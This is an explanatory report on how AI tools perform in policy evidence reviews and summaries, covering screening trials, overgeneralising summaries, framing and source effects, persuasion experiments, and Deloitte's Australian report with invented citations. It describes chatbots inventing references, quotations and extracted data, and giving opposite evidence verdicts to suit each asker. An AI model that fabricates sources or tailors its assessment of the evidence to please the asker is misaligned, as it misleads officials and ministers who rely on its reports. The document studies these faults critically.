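In early 2024 two British departments, DSIT and the Department for Culture, Media and Sport, helped to test whether AI could speed up a rapid evidence review, a shortened evidence synthesis made to a policy deadline. The Behavioural Insights Team (BIT), a consultancy that began as a government unit, asked two junior researchers how the spread of new technology affects growth and productivity in Britain. *AI-Assisted vs human-only evidence review* (Egan, Leak-Smith and colleagues, 2025) reports that the two worked separately, with the same brief and rules on which studies to include. One searched with Google and Google Scholar. The other found papers with the AI tools Elicit and Consensus, screened and summarised them with Claude 2, and used Claude and ChatGPT to help with the writing.

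| Phase | Hours without AI | Hours with AI |
|---|---|---|
| Searching | 23 | 16 |
| Choosing studies | 10 | 14 |
| Analysing studies | 34 | 15 |
| Drawing them together | 32.5 | 18.5 |
| Revising the draft | 18.25 | 27 |
| Total | 117.75 | 90.5 |

The researcher with AI took 23% less time overall. The saving was 36% before revisions, but the officials who read both drafts thought the AI-assisted one was weaker, and it took longer to revise. One reader compared it to an "undergrad essay". Claude also made some mistakes in screening, such as incorrectly recording that one study did not cover Britain when a footnote showed that it did.

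The two finished reviews each reached three conclusions. Two were similar across the reviews, but the third was completely different. The human-only review recommended making it easier for firms to compare business services, while the AI-assisted review recommended that manufacturers adopt robots.

### What one pair of reviews can show

The two reviews had only four sources in common. Another 16 appeared only in the human-only review, and 18 only in the AI-assisted one.

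Only one person used each method, so this difference could come from the tools or from the people. Two researchers who both used Google Scholar might have disagreed nearly as much about such a broad topic, but BIT did not test this. The tools probably played some part, because the first pages of Google Scholar and Elicit results for the same question had no papers in common. The time saving is also uncertain, because one researcher may work faster than the other.

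The overlap does allow a rough estimate of how much both researchers missed. The human-only list contained 4 of the 22 studies on the AI-assisted list, or 18%. If the researchers had picked independently from the same pool of relevant studies, the 20 studies on the human-only list would also be about 18% of that pool, which would make its size

20 × 22 ÷ 4 = 110 studies.

This estimate is probably too high, because search tools that rank papers differently reduce the overlap between reviews. It is also very imprecise, because it is based on only four shared studies. Even if the true number were 55, each review would have left out most of the relevant research. A department that commissions one rapid review, with or without AI, should expect a second competent reviewer to find different studies.

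### A pilot for the Foreign Office

A larger pilot for the Foreign, Commonwealth and Development Office produced less encouraging results. *Exploring the utility of artificial intelligence (AI) research tools* (Avis, Ball and colleagues, 2026) describes how ten researchers tried three AI tools on 19 pieces of work between October 2024 and April 2025. The researchers worked for Knowledge for Development and Diplomacy (K4DD), a programme that answers the department's questions, mostly with reviews based on six days of research.

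The K4DD team rated the tools "ideal" for four of the 19 pieces, "tolerable" for one, "superficial" for 11 and "no use" for three. The tools helped most at the start, when researchers were getting to know a topic or clarifying the question. They helped less with judging the quality of sources and with writing.

These ratings are the researchers' opinions, and nobody measured whether the tools found the right studies. K4DD told researchers not to use AI to write the reviews and, for legal and confidentiality reasons, banned them from uploading documents. The upload ban ruled out giving Claude whole papers to summarise, the task in which AI had saved BIT's researcher the most time.

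The tools have also changed since both tests. Avis and colleagues cite Haman and Školník, who found in 2023 that two thirds of the papers ChatGPT listed for a literature review did not exist, and advised against using it for research. Two years later, Haman and Školník repeated the experiment with ChatGPT's Deep Research tool and strongly recommended it.

### How an automated review works

In the BIT and K4DD tests, a researcher decided when to use AI, but other systems automate nearly the whole review. In *AutoSynthesis*, Taherinezhad, Maier and colleagues (2026) used one such system to examine whether messages written by LLMs persuade people more than other messages, mostly written by humans.

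First, an LLM turned the question into a protocol, with search terms and rules for which studies to include. The system searched five databases and found 28 records. Simple filters on titles and abstracts cut these to 25. It then downloaded the full papers where it could, and an LLM judged 19 of them eligible. LLMs copied out the results of each experiment and deleted any numbers they could not find in the paper. Only eight papers reported enough detail to use. Ordinary statistical code, with no LLM involved, converted their results to a common scale and pooled them in a meta-analysis.

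The automated review's pooled result favoured LLMs by 0.143 standard deviations (95% confidence interval 0.059 to 0.226). A published meta-analysis by human researchers on the same question found 0.020, close to zero. Taherinezhad and colleagues call the two conclusions "broadly similar" because the gap is within a tolerance of 0.20 that other researchers have used. But that tolerance is larger than either estimate. An official who read the automated review would probably tell a minister that LLMs are slightly more persuasive, while one who read the human review would report no clear difference.

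The system included five of the seven studies in the human review. Its search missed one of the other two, and it could not get the PDF of the second. It also added three studies, one of which was about whether people liked the messages, not whether the messages persuaded them. Taherinezhad and colleagues attribute the gap mainly to the choice of studies. Extraction probably contributed too, because the two reviews' figures for the same seven results correlated only moderately (0.69).

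### Sensitivity and specificity

Researchers usually score screening by its sensitivity and specificity. Suppose a search returns 1,000 records, of which 100 belong in the review and 900 don't. Sensitivity is the share of the 100 that the screener keeps, and specificity is the share of the 900 that the screener rejects. A screener with 90% sensitivity and 98% specificity keeps 90 relevant records, wrongly rejects 10 and lets through 18 irrelevant ones.

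Wrongly rejecting the 10 relevant papers matters more than wrongly keeping the 18 irrelevant ones, because reviewers can discard irrelevant papers when they read the full text but will never see the rejected ones. Overall accuracy is a poor measure of this problem because 90% of the records were irrelevant, so a screener that rejected every record would be 90% accurate and still miss every relevant paper.

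### AI against human reviewers

Some of the best results for AI come from otto-SR, a system that Christian Cao of the University of Toronto and colleagues tested in *Automation of Systematic Reviews with Large Language Models* (2025). It screens records, extracts data and rates each study's risk of bias, but people must give it the search results. A comparison of review tools in *meta-pipe* (2026) confirms that otto-SR does not devise the search.

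| Task | Test material | otto-SR | Human researchers |
|---|---|---|---|
| Screening (sensitivity) | 32,357 records from 5 reviews | 96.7% | 81.7% |
| Screening (specificity) | The same records | 97.9% | 98.1% |
| Extraction (accuracy) | 4,495 data points from 7 reviews | 93.1% | 79.7% |

The human researchers missed about 18% of the eligible studies, and otto-SR missed about 3%. Cao and colleagues scored screening against the original reviewers' final decisions. For extraction, they had people settle disagreements without knowing the source of each answer. otto-SR's risk-of-bias ratings agreed almost perfectly with the reference ratings for randomised trials (0.98 on a scale where 1 is perfect), but less well for studies of diagnostic tests (0.74).

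The team then used otto-SR to redo and update 12 Cochrane reviews. It found 114 eligible studies, compared with 64 in the originals. The new studies and data made the main result statistically significant in two reviews and removed significance in one. Cao told a conference in May 2026 that otto-SR did about 12 years of human work in two days. But two people verified its output before the team ran the final meta-analyses, so the changed results reflect the combined work of AI and human checkers.

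The human reviewers in the comparison may have been weak. They were graduate-level researchers, and people have scored much better in other tests. Elicit, which sells a competing tool, reports that two human reviewers screening abstracts had a sensitivity of 98% but a specificity of only 69%. Reviewers can nearly always miss fewer relevant studies by keeping more doubtful ones, so a fair comparison must include both measures.

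Smaller tests mostly support the results on screening and extraction. *Artificial intelligence-driven study selection in systematic reviews* reports that two older models, Llama 3.1 and Gemini 2.0 Flash, kept at least 90% of the eligible studies in each of five reviews when screening abstracts. A third, Qwen 2.5, kept 77% to 89%. In *Artificial Intelligence-Assisted Systematic Literature Reviews in Metabolic Phenotyping*, AI took about 10 hours to screen studies, extract data and rate risk of bias, while pairs of people took about 116 hours. The AI's accuracy averaged 92%.

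Officials are more likely to work with AI than to let it work alone, but there is less evidence on people and AI working together. *A foundation model for human-AI collaboration in medical literature mining* describes a pilot in which two researchers extracted data with 85% accuracy when they had AI's answers to check, and 80% when they didn't. They were also 27% faster with AI. *Efficacy of a Large Language Model Data Extraction System in Evidence Reviews* describes a randomised trial in which people were about 23% faster with an LLM, but the difference could have been due to chance. They made no mistakes with or without it, but there were only 20 items in total.

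When set up carefully, AI can screen records and extract data about as well as trained researchers, and sometimes better, but it still occasionally makes things up. Helms Andersen, Marcussen and colleagues found seven invented answers from two AI tools, about 4% of the extracted data, in *Using Artificial Intelligence Tools as Second Reviewers for Data Extraction*. They propose that AI replace the second human extractor and that another person compare its answers with those of the first extractor.

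### Worse results from whole reviews

AI has done much worse when it had to choose the studies and write the conclusions too. *MetaSyn* (Xie, Su and colleagues, 2026) collected 422 published meta-analyses and tested AI systems on 86 of them. The systems received each research question and searched a database of 140,585 articles. The best search tool put 91.7% of the right studies in its top 200 results, but the reports LLMs wrote from such results listed at most 51.2% of the right studies.

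Better searching would not have solved this, because even when Xie and colleagues gave GPT-5.4 the right studies and nothing else, its reports listed only 48% of them. The systems also had to conclude whether the answer was positive, negative or mixed. Their conclusions matched the published meta-analysis between 51% and 62% of the time, whereas random guessing would match it a third of the time.

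These results probably differ from otto-SR's partly because most of the systems in MetaSyn had to read up to 200 abstracts and write the whole report in one go, while otto-SR screened abstracts and full papers as a separate step. BIT's researcher had also found that Claude made fewer mistakes with one paper at a time. But separate screening isn't enough on its own, since one system in MetaSyn screened the abstracts first and still ended up with only 39% of the right studies.

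*PARIS* (2026) cites a test of 18 LLMs in which the results depended strongly on how researchers worded the rules for including studies. An official who asks a chatbot for the evidence on a question is doing something closer to MetaSyn than to otto-SR.

Newer models have not removed the problem. *ReviewPilot* (Xue, Zhou and colleagues, 2026) tested three recent LLMs, including one from OpenAI's GPT-6 family, on 5,614 abstracts about four infectious diseases. The paper's system had a best screening score of 0.776, where 1 is perfect, on a measure that counts both missed and wrongly kept studies. This score may overstate the system's performance because the researchers had used the same abstracts to improve it.

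However, a low score can reflect the standard the model is scored against. In *Development and evaluation of prompts for a large language model*, GPT-4o kept every study included in the finished review, but it kept as few as 58% of the records that human screeners had passed at the abstract stage. The human reviewers later excluded many of the records they had passed.

### One-sided errors

A sensitivity score measures the share of relevant studies a system finds, but not which conclusion the missed studies supported. The invented assistant in this report's opening section found 9 of the 12 studies on average, a sensitivity of 75%, but it misled the reader because it missed more of the studies that opposed the policy. An assistant that found 75% of the studies on each side would have had the same score without misleading the reader.

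Very high sensitivity limits the damage. With otto-SR's 96.7%, a system would miss an average of 0.4 studies out of 12. Even if every missed study opposed the policy, the odds would be only

2^0.4 ≈ 1.3 to 1,

or about 57%. But this protection covers screening alone. A one-sided search would already have left studies out before otto-SR saw the list.

Testers could check for one-sided errors by reporting sensitivity separately for favourable and unfavourable studies, but the headline figures in these evaluations aren't split this way. Cochrane plans a trial that may come closer, though it has no results yet. *Cochrane Evaluation of (Semi-) Automated Review Methods (CESAR)* sets out how researchers will compare AI tools with human-only work inside real Cochrane reviews, adding and dropping tools as results come in. They will assess the impact of errors as well as accuracy, in line with the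 RAISE principles on responsible use of AI in evidence synthesis.

When AI is scored against published reviews, it also isn't penalized for repeating their omissions. If reviewers never saw the unpublished Tamiflu trials, a system that also missed them would get a perfect score.

### Paywalls, famous papers and retractions

AutoSynthesis lost one of seven studies because it could not get the PDF. People can sometimes get a paywalled paper through a university library or by writing to the researchers. Seven studies are too few to estimate how often this happens in general, and missing papers bias a review only if they differ from the ones that are free to read. Readers can't judge whether they differ without knowing which papers the system failed to open.

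*Transforming Rapid Evidence Assessments with Artificial Intelligence* (2025), from Britain's Department for Business and Trade, describes its prototype tool, which searches a large research database and recommends papers. The tool discards any paper without an abstract, and users can tell it to prefer open-access sources. One tester praised it for providing "a solid evidence base within minutes", but the department has published no test of whether it finds the right papers.

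An AI tool that reads only abstracts could easily repeat unsupported conclusions, even when it finds the right paper. Some of the diet drink reviews, for example, had favourable conclusions that their results did not support.

AI tools may also favour papers that are already famous. Avis and colleagues noticed that one of K4DD's tools favoured well-cited papers, typically by academics in the Global North, though they did not measure how often. That is a serious limitation for a department that wants evidence about poorer countries. Algaba and colleagues (2024) measured the preference for well-cited papers in *Large Language Models Reflect Human Citation Patterns with a Heightened Citation Bias*. They removed the references from machine learning papers and asked LLMs to suggest replacements. The suggested papers that existed had more citations than the original references, even after allowing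 for the papers' age.

BIT's comparison may show a similar pattern. Eight of the 22 studies in the AI-assisted review dated from 2000 to 2009, compared with one of the 20 in the human-only review, and older papers have had more time to collect citations. But each review had only one researcher, so the difference could also reflect their personal preferences. People also favour well-known papers. The researcher working without AI found many sources through other papers' reference lists, which lead mostly to work that others have already cited.

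Retracted studies are a simpler problem, but AI can still miss them. In *Does ChatGPT ignore article retractions and other reliability concerns?*, Thelwall and colleagues (2025) asked a small OpenAI model from 2024 to assess 217 articles 30 times each. All the articles had been retracted or had other known problems, but none of the 6,510 answers mentioned this. A tool that looked up every source in a database of retractions would catch most such cases, but only after the journal had retracted the article, which took 25 years for the ghostwritten glyphosate review.

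## Experiments on AI summaries and the people who read them

After officials find the right studies, they have to summarize them for the minister. A chatbot can mislead here without inventing anything, for instance by dropping a caveat, as British ministers did with Southwood's warning about BSE. An official can also slant a summary unintentionally by telling the chatbot who will read it. Researchers have tested chatbots for both problems, and have tested whether people correct a slant in what a chatbot gives them.

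### Claims broader than the study

Overgeneralisation means that a summary claims more than the study it summarises. *Generalization Bias in Large Language Model Summarization of Scientific Research* (Peters and Chin-Yee, 2025) looked for it in 4,900 summaries by ten LLMs. The models summarised 200 abstracts and 100 full articles on clinical studies. Two coders checked the originals and the summaries for three kinds of broad claim. A third researcher, who did not know where the summaries came from, coded 100 texts and largely agreed with the two coders.

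| What changed | The original | The LLM's summary |
|---|---|---|
| A result about particular patients became a claim about a whole group | Two weekly doses of dulaglutide controlled blood sugar better than a placebo over 26 weeks in young people with type 2 diabetes | Dulaglutide is "an effective and safe treatment option" for young people with type 2 diabetes |
| The past tense became the present | Drinking caffeinated coffee "did not result in" significantly more early heartbeats | Caffeinated coffee "does not significantly increase" early heartbeats |
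| A description became advice | The findings have "immediate implications for government communicators" | Government communicators "should consider using more formal communication designs" |

Peters and Chin-Yee also compared the LLMs' summaries of full articles with summaries that medical experts had written for NEJM Journal Watch, a digest for doctors. The experts' summaries made broad claims about as often as the articles did. The odds of a broad claim were 4.85 times as high in the LLMs' summaries as in the experts' (95% confidence interval 3.06 to 7.70). As with the passive smoking reviews, the ratio of shares is smaller than the odds ratio. If 30% of the experts' summaries had contained a broad claim, about 68% of the LLMs' would have.

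The ratio also varied widely by model, from about 2 for GPT-4 Turbo to 29 for DeepSeek. The comparison with experts left out Claude, which overgeneralised least when summarising abstracts, so 4.85 is probably too high for LLMs in general. The experts also set a high standard, since they were specialists writing for other specialists. University press officers often exaggerate research, and the study did not test civil servants with limited time.

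### Asking for accuracy

When Peters and Chin-Yee told models not to introduce any inaccuracies, most of the models overgeneralised more often. The table shows the share of summaries that contained at least one broad claim. The models summarised 100 medical abstracts, 20% of which contained such a claim.

| Model | Asked only to summarise | Also told to avoid inaccuracies |
|---|---|---|
| GPT-3.5 Turbo | 34% | 46% |
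| GPT-4 Turbo | 50% | 56% |
| ChatGPT-4o | 65% | 80% |
| LLaMA 3.3 70B | 89% | 93% |
| DeepSeek | 46% | 87% |
| Claude 3.5 Sonnet | 31% | 24% |

Only Claude 3.5 Sonnet improved. Across the models, the instruction nearly doubled the odds of a broad claim (odds ratio 1.90, 95% confidence interval 1.11 to 3.26). Peters and Chin-Yee suggest that mentioning inaccuracy may have made it more likely, much as people told not to think of an elephant will think of one, but they did not test this. The instruction may also have produced longer summaries, which would have had more chances to be counted as overgeneralised, since one broad claim was enough and the analysis did not adjust for length.

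An LLM's "temperature" setting, which controls how much randomness goes into its choice of words, made more difference than the instruction. The odds of a broad claim were 76% lower at a temperature of 0 than at 0.7. Officials who use a chatbot through its website usually can't change this setting.

### How much does a change of tense matter?

The test is strict about tense. For the four older models whose results Peters and Chin-Yee break down by type, the number of overgeneralised summaries equals the number that changed the past tense to the present. A claim that coffee does not cause early heartbeats is broader than a claim that it did not cause them in one trial, but many readers would take both to mean much the same. Peters and Chin-Yee checked only whether the original text made the broader claims, not whether those claims were justified.

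Turning a description into advice would matter more in a submission to a minister, but the older models did this in only a few per cent of their summaries.

The problem may also be mostly a medical one, because medical journals encourage cautious wording. Only 20 of the 100 medical abstracts contained a broad claim, compared with 88 of the 100 from general science and psychology journals. In GPT-4 Turbo's summaries, the medical figure rose to 50, but the figure for general science and psychology rose only to 91. An official who works on schools or prisons will mostly read research from this second group, where scientists have often overgeneralised already and a faithful summary passes their overly broad claims on to the minister.

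### Newer models

Developers have since replaced all ten models with newer ones, so these rates are weak evidence about the chatbots officials use in December 2026. Peters and Chin-Yee also found that newer models tended to do worse than older ones, but that trend may not have continued. Two later studies examined more recent models, though neither repeated the test.

*Artificial Intelligence Can Match Domain Experts in Evidence Extraction and Critical Appraisal* (2026) reports more encouraging results from LLMs that answered detailed questions about papers on microbes and cancer. GPT-5 and Gemini 2.5 Pro introduced no distortions in 75 answers each, while smaller models introduced a few. But the larger models omitted more information than the smaller ones, and different models tended to omit the same information. Two officials who checked each other's work with different chatbots could therefore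 both miss the same caveat.

The other study suggests why LLMs may favour broad claims. In *Generics in science communication*, Peters, Bertazzoli and colleagues (2026) asked people, ChatGPT-5 and DeepSeek to judge sentences such as "statins reduce cardiovascular events", which describe a whole category without saying how many cases they cover. Members of the public found such sentences more credible and more widely applicable than most scientists did, and the LLMs rated them higher still. ChatGPT-5 also preferred this style for reporting research, whereas people clearly disliked it. The researchers raise the possibility that LLMs are less likely to qualify sweeping sentences because they treat them as well supported.

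### Summaries for a particular donor

CGIAR, a network of agricultural research centres, ran a small test that was closer to briefing work, described in *Can AI Actually Understand Independent Evidence?* (2026). CGIAR gave ChatGPT, Claude and Microsoft Copilot six of its evaluations and strategic reviews, and each chatbot summarised every document for four donors, producing 72 summaries. Staff supplied a note on each donor's priorities and preferred language, and one team member scored the results.

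Claude scored highest overall, and its summaries stayed closest to the sources. Copilot's summaries were the most specific. ChatGPT's were the clearest and most polished, but they scored lowest overall, and a third needed substantial revision because they were too generic or superficial. A busy reader who judged the summaries by how well they read would have chosen the lowest-scoring chatbot. All three did worse on country studies with complicated methods, which seem hard to shorten without losing detail.

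The ranking came from one scorer and one wording of the request, so it could easily change. CGIAR also did not measure whether checking the drafts took less time than writing them. It concludes that chatbots are useful for drafting but that staff should not publish the drafts unchecked.

CGIAR counted it as a strength when a summary suited its donor. It is reasonable to consider the donor when choosing which findings to mention first, but it becomes a problem when the chatbot also changes its assessment of the evidence to suit them.

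### One question, two answers

Framing sensitivity is a change in a model's answer caused by who is asking or how they word the question, when the evidence is the same. In 2026 AlgorithmWatch tested for it with requests like those officials might make. Some official guidance advises staff to tell a chatbot who a briefing is for, so the tests varied details like this.

In one test, a policy analyst preparing for a hearing in the German parliament asked the chatbot to reply to two emails about AI regulation. One was from the office of Saskia Esken, a centre-left politician, and the other from the office of Friedrich Merz, the centre-right leader. Both offices wanted to be "evidence-based" and asked which position the evidence most strongly supported. The chatbot's reply to Esken's office favoured strong regulation, while its reply to Merz's office favoured caution about sweeping regulation,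 each with medium confidence.

The two emails differed in more than the politician's name. Esken's office worried that weak rules would entrench the largest firms, while Merz's office worried that broad rules would burden smaller ones. The request also included an instruction to be as helpful as possible to each recipient. The test therefore can't separate the effect of the name from that of the stated worries.

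That matters less to an official, because real requests often contain such hints. A human adviser might also give the two offices different talking points, but the question about the evidence has at most one correct answer, and each office would have seen only the reply that agreed with its own view.

AlgorithmWatch stresses that its tests were small and found no universal pattern. Similar changes sometimes made no difference, and sometimes the chatbot pointed out that the request assumed a conclusion. So the tests show that a reversal can happen, but not how often.

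### The same argument under another name

AlgorithmWatch also describes a source-attribution effect, where a model judges the same text differently depending on its stated source. On a scale from 0 to 1, Claude Sonnet 4 rated an argument that climate policy should include nuclear power at 0.72 when no source was named. The rating rose to 0.78 when the supposed source was an economic institute at ETH Zurich, a Swiss university, and fell to 0.58 when it was the Swiss Energy Foundation, which campaigns against nuclear power.

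Claude explained that it was "highly implausible" for the foundation to support nuclear power. This suspicion was correct, since the attribution was made up for the test. But Claude was asked how strong the argument was, and the argument's reasoning and evidence had not changed.

These figures come from *Epistemic Constitutionalism* (Loi, 2026). Loi, who also co-wrote AlgorithmWatch's article, ran 26 evaluations with Claude Sonnet 4 and GPT-4o. In eight of them, the model rated every source the same. In most of the 26, the model gave its ratings one after another in a single conversation, so earlier answers could have affected later ones. Loi originally wrote that each rating started afresh, but in October 2026 he corrected this and withdrew the paper's effect sizes and several claims about causes.

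Loi's larger study, *The Argument and the Letterhead* (2026), avoided the problem by requesting each rating separately. It collected 2,976 ratings from five chatbots and one automated evaluator, and Loi registered the design in advance. Two of the rated texts were opposing arguments about American AI policy. The table shows GPT-6 Sol's average ratings when the request attributed them to CODEPINK, a left-wing anti-war group, or to the College Republicans.

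| Argument | CODEPINK | College Republicans |
|---|---|---|
| AI policy should focus on national security | 0.359 | 0.639 |
| AI policy should focus on civil rights | 0.742 | 0.721 |

GPT-6 Sol rated CODEPINK 0.28 lower on national security, with almost no gap on civil rights, so the effect depended on the combination of source and argument, not on the source alone. Loi found combined effects of more than 0.05 in both German and Swiss comparisons for GPT-6 Sol, Claude Sonnet 4.5 and Claude Sonnet 5. The effects were smaller for GPT-4o on every pair tested, so newer models have not eliminated this flaw.

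Loi did not collect ratings without a named source in this study, so nobody can tell whether CODEPINK's name lowered the rating or the College Republicans' name raised it. A mismatch between the source and the argument is a plausible explanation, but Loi did not separate it from other differences, such as how much each group knows about the subject.

The source mattered a great deal in the passive smoking reviews, so chatbots should not be made to ignore sources altogether. Loi argues that an unexpected source can even make a claim more credible, because people rarely argue against their own interests without a good reason. In one early evaluation, Claude gave a higher rating to an argument for loosening Germany's limits on public debt when it came from Christian Lindner, a politician known for defending those limits. But in another, Claude gave a lower rating to an argument for keeping the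 limits when it came from a think tank that usually favours public spending.

Officials can't easily correct for an effect that goes in both directions. Loi suggests judging the source separately from the argument. An official could ask the model to rate the argument with the source's name removed, and then ask about the source. That would not help with a well-known text that the model can recognise.

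### Plausible reasons for Romanian laws

In *Can Commercial LLMs Be Parliamentary Political Companions?*, Lucau and Voicu (2026) tested whether LLMs could work out the reasons behind proposed laws. They removed the official explanatory memorandum from each of 15 Romanian legislative proposals. Six LLMs then each tried to predict the missing memorandum five times per proposal, and another LLM scored the 450 results from 1 to 5 for closeness to the originals.

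Claude Haiku 4.5 and two versions of GPT-5 averaged about 4.6, while three versions of Meta's Llama averaged between 3.75 and 4.0. All six models did best on routine proposals, such as those that put EU directives into Romanian law, and worst on proposals with a particular political history, such as one that set aside money for a religious institution. For the latter, the models tended to write plausible general reasons instead of the ones the proposers had given.

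Factual errors were harder to spot in otherwise competent drafts. Claude Haiku 4.5 scored 4.45 for covering the right arguments but 4.09 for factual accuracy. Some of its drafts cited articles of law that did not exist or gave wrong dates. Lucau and Voicu think a legislator's staff might trust a draft with such errors because its structure and vocabulary are right, but they did not test this on any staff.

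The scores are probably too high. The judging LLM never gave a score below 3 and tended to prefer longer answers, and the three highest-scoring models wrote the longest ones. An official memorandum is also a politician's case for a bill, and it can leave out the real motive or ignore contrary evidence. A high score therefore shows that a model can write a convincing official justification, which is useful for drafting but not for judging whether the law is a good idea.

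### Writing with an opinionated assistant

Experiments on writing suggest that people often move towards a draft's slant instead of correcting it, so a slanted draft could do harm when an official uses it.

*Writing with AI help can shift your opinions* (Waldron, 2023) describes an early experiment. Maurice Jakesch, then a doctoral student at Cornell, asked more than 1,500 people to write a paragraph on whether social media is good for society. Some had an AI assistant that suggested text for or against social media. They were twice as likely as people who wrote without AI to take the side its suggestions favored, and significantly more likely to say afterwards that they held that view.

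The survey answers suggest that at least some people who accepted suggested text to finish the task quickly did believe what they had written, and a larger study has since found the same thing on other topics. Sterling Williams-Ceci, Mor Naaman and colleagues published two experiments in *Science Advances* in March 2026, with 2,582 participants in total, according to beSpacific's *Biased AI writing assistants shift users' attitudes on societal issues; Synthetic Sources?*. Participants wrote about issues such as the death penalty and whether people with criminal convictions should be able to vote.

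Particle.news' *Biased AI Autocomplete Can Shift Opinions, Peer-Reviewed Study Finds* reports that participants' views moved about half a point towards the assistant's position on a scale from 1 to 5. Views moved even among people who did not accept the suggested text. Most participants thought the suggestions were reasonable and did not notice the bias or the change in their own opinions.

Suggestions that appeared as people wrote shifted their attitudes more than arguments written in advance did, according to Digital Watch's *Biased AI suggestions shift societal attitudes*. The researchers attribute this to people persuading themselves when they put a view into their own words. If so, an official who drafts a submission with an AI assistant may be more easily swayed than a minister who reads the finished paper.

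The participants, though, gave personal opinions and had no boss to check them, whereas an official writes for someone else, knows that colleagues will question the argument and may care more about getting it right. These experiments also used assistants that researchers had deliberately biased, always in one direction. An ordinary chatbot's slant may be weaker, or may vary from one question to the next, which would probably influence people less.

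### A second opinion on the budget

In *Biased AI can Influence Political Decision-Making*, Fisher and colleagues (2024) gave people a task closer to government work. About 300 American Republicans and Democrats divided a budget among four areas of public spending. They got feedback on their first version from a chatbot, discussed it with the chatbot and then made a final decision. Participants also gave their opinions on unfamiliar political topics before and after talking to the chatbot.

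Each participant used a randomly assigned liberal, conservative or neutral chatbot, without being told which. People with a biased chatbot tended to move towards its side on both tasks, even when that side opposed their own party. People who knew more about AI moved somewhat less, but the relationship was weak.

In the budget task, participants made a decision before they saw any advice. This makes it a useful test of an obvious safeguard, which is to ask officials to form their own view first. The chatbot still influenced the result. But the participants had no evidence on the budget beyond what they already knew, and an official with a Treasury costing would have more reason to keep their original decision.

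### Do warnings help?

In the *Science Advances* experiments, Williams-Ceci and colleagues warned some participants before they wrote, and others afterwards, that the assistant might be biased. Neither warning prevented the shift in opinions.

Warnings have worked better when people argue with a chatbot. In *Perceived Political Bias in LLMs Reduces Persuasive Abilities* (2026), people were less persuaded by a conversation with ChatGPT if they had first read that it may be politically biased. *A light-touch AI literacy intervention helps protect against AI political persuasion* (2026) tested a general warning about AI persuasion in two studies, and also tested a more specific warning in one of them. As the title indicates, the warnings gave some protection.

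The setting may explain the difference. People in a political conversation with a chatbot can see that it is arguing for a position and can argue back, while people who accept half a sentence from a writing assistant may not think of it as an argument. Summaries seem closer to the writing assistant's suggestions, since people read them for information. A disclaimer at the bottom of a chatbot's window that it can make mistakes is therefore unlikely to be enough.

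A warning that works can also do harm. The people who had read that ChatGPT was biased did not become better judges of evidence. Their conversations suggested that they defended their party's view by dismissing the chatbot's evidence and offering counterarguments. The doctors who distrusted all industry-funded trials made a similar mistake. A minister could use a general warning about AI as an excuse to ignore a summary whose conclusion they disliked.

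### Officials and advice from algorithms

Most of these participants were members of the public. Civil servants might resist bad advice better because they have training and professional duties. The best evidence on this comes from three Dutch experiments in *Human AI interactions in public sector decision making* (Alon-Barkat and Busuioc, 2023), although the experiments tested a simple prediction and not an LLM.

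In three experiments, participants judged teachers' performance. They saw a prediction that contradicted other evidence about the teacher, and the researchers told them it came from either an algorithm or a human expert. Participants showed no automation bias in any of the experiments, meaning that they did not follow the algorithm more often than the expert. The second experiment had 904 participants, and the third had 1,345 civil servants.

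This result is only partly reassuring, because people did not give the algorithm special treatment but could still have followed bad advice from both sources. If the same were true of summaries, officials would trust a chatbot's draft about as much as a colleague's. Whether that is too much trust depends on which makes more mistakes and whether the official can spot them.

The second experiment found a different problem, which Alon-Barkat and Busuioc call selective adherence. Participants were more likely to follow a prediction of poor performance when the teacher belonged to an ethnic minority that people often stereotype negatively. It made no significant difference whether the prediction came from the algorithm or the expert. So even when a tool is neutral, readers can introduce bias by accepting its output only when it confirms what they already believe.

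The civil servants did not show this pattern. Alon-Barkat and Busuioc ran that experiment soon after the Dutch childcare benefits scandal, in which the authorities had relied on a discriminatory algorithm. The scandal may have made civil servants unusually alert to the danger. If so, the result might not hold in another country, or in the Netherlands a few years later.

*What is Human in Judgment?* (2026) compared a sample from the US Military Academy with the general public and found the military sample less prone to automation bias. The researchers think training in decision-making, and in AI specifically, can reduce this bias. They also found that reducing it does not necessarily reduce the opposite fault, algorithm aversion, where people reject good advice because it comes from a machine.

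None of these experiments asked an official to write policy advice from an AI summary. That task is harder because an official who asked a chatbot for a summary to save time may not have read the studies it covers. The participants who judged teachers had the contrary evidence in front of them, so they could see that the prediction might be wrong. In *How human–AI feedback loops alter human perceptual, emotional and social judgements*, people also had the evidence, a set of faces that looked more sad or more happy overall, but they changed their answer 33% of the time when a biased AI disagreed with them, compared with 0.3% when it agreed.

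## Government documents with invented sources

An AI summary can mislead even when every source in it is real, but an AI system can also invent a source by making up a reference, quotation or event. In 2025 and 2026, readers found invented sources, or what looked like them, in four documents that governments had already published: a review of Australian welfare penalties, an American report on children's health and two American notices about grants to prevent teenage pregnancy.

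### Deloitte's review of welfare penalties in Australia

Australia's Targeted Compliance Framework is a largely automated system for penalising people on unemployment benefits who miss appointments or don't meet other obligations. They collect demerit points, and the system can suspend their payments. In December 2024 the Department of Employment and Workplace Relations hired the consultancy Deloitte, for about A$440,000, to check whether the system was working as intended. Deloitte's 237-page report, published in July 2025, described software defects and rules in the system that nobody could clearly trace to the law.

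Chris Rudge, who researches health and welfare law at the University of Sydney, noticed that the report cited a book by Lisa Burton Crawford, a law professor at the same university. He had never heard of the book. Paoli (2025), in *Deloitte was caught using AI in $290,000 report*, quotes his reaction that it was "either hallucinated by AI or the world's best kept secret". (The price in the headline is in US dollars.)

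Rudge alerted journalists. On 22 August, Tania Rishniw, a deputy secretary at the department, forwarded one journalist's list of errors to Deloitte and asked for an answer that day (Rishniw, 2025, *Urgent response requested*). The department later released her correspondence under freedom of information law.

| What Deloitte cited | What exists |
|---|---|
| Two books by Burton Crawford on the rule of law, with page numbers | Blog posts by her with similar titles, and a 2017 book on the Australian constitution |
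| A 2012 law journal article by Carolyn Adams | Apparently nothing |
| A 2024 article by Terry Carney, in support of modular software design | An article by Carney in the same journal issue, with a different title, which argues against excessive conditions on benefits |
| A quotation from a federal judge in the Amato case | The case, but not the quotation |

The false quotation was probably the most serious error. In the 2019 Amato case, the government conceded that it had unlawfully demanded money from a former claimant under Robodebt, an earlier automated scheme for recovering benefit debts. That history made an accurate account of the case especially important to the department. Rudge told the Associated Press that Deloitte had misstated the law to a government that relied on its report.

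Deloitte was slow to tell its client that it had used AI. According to Rishniw, its staff apologised at once but described the errors as poorly transcribed citations. On 2 September Deloitte wrote to a different department, Finance, that it had used generative AI to summarise a legal case and to complete and format citations, which had likely contributed to the errors. It added that Rishniw's department already knew the cause. Rishniw replied that "at no point was the department advised" of this, and asked Deloitte to correct the record. She also wanted the final instalment of the fee back, and Deloitte agreed to repay the A$97,587.11, about 22% of the price.

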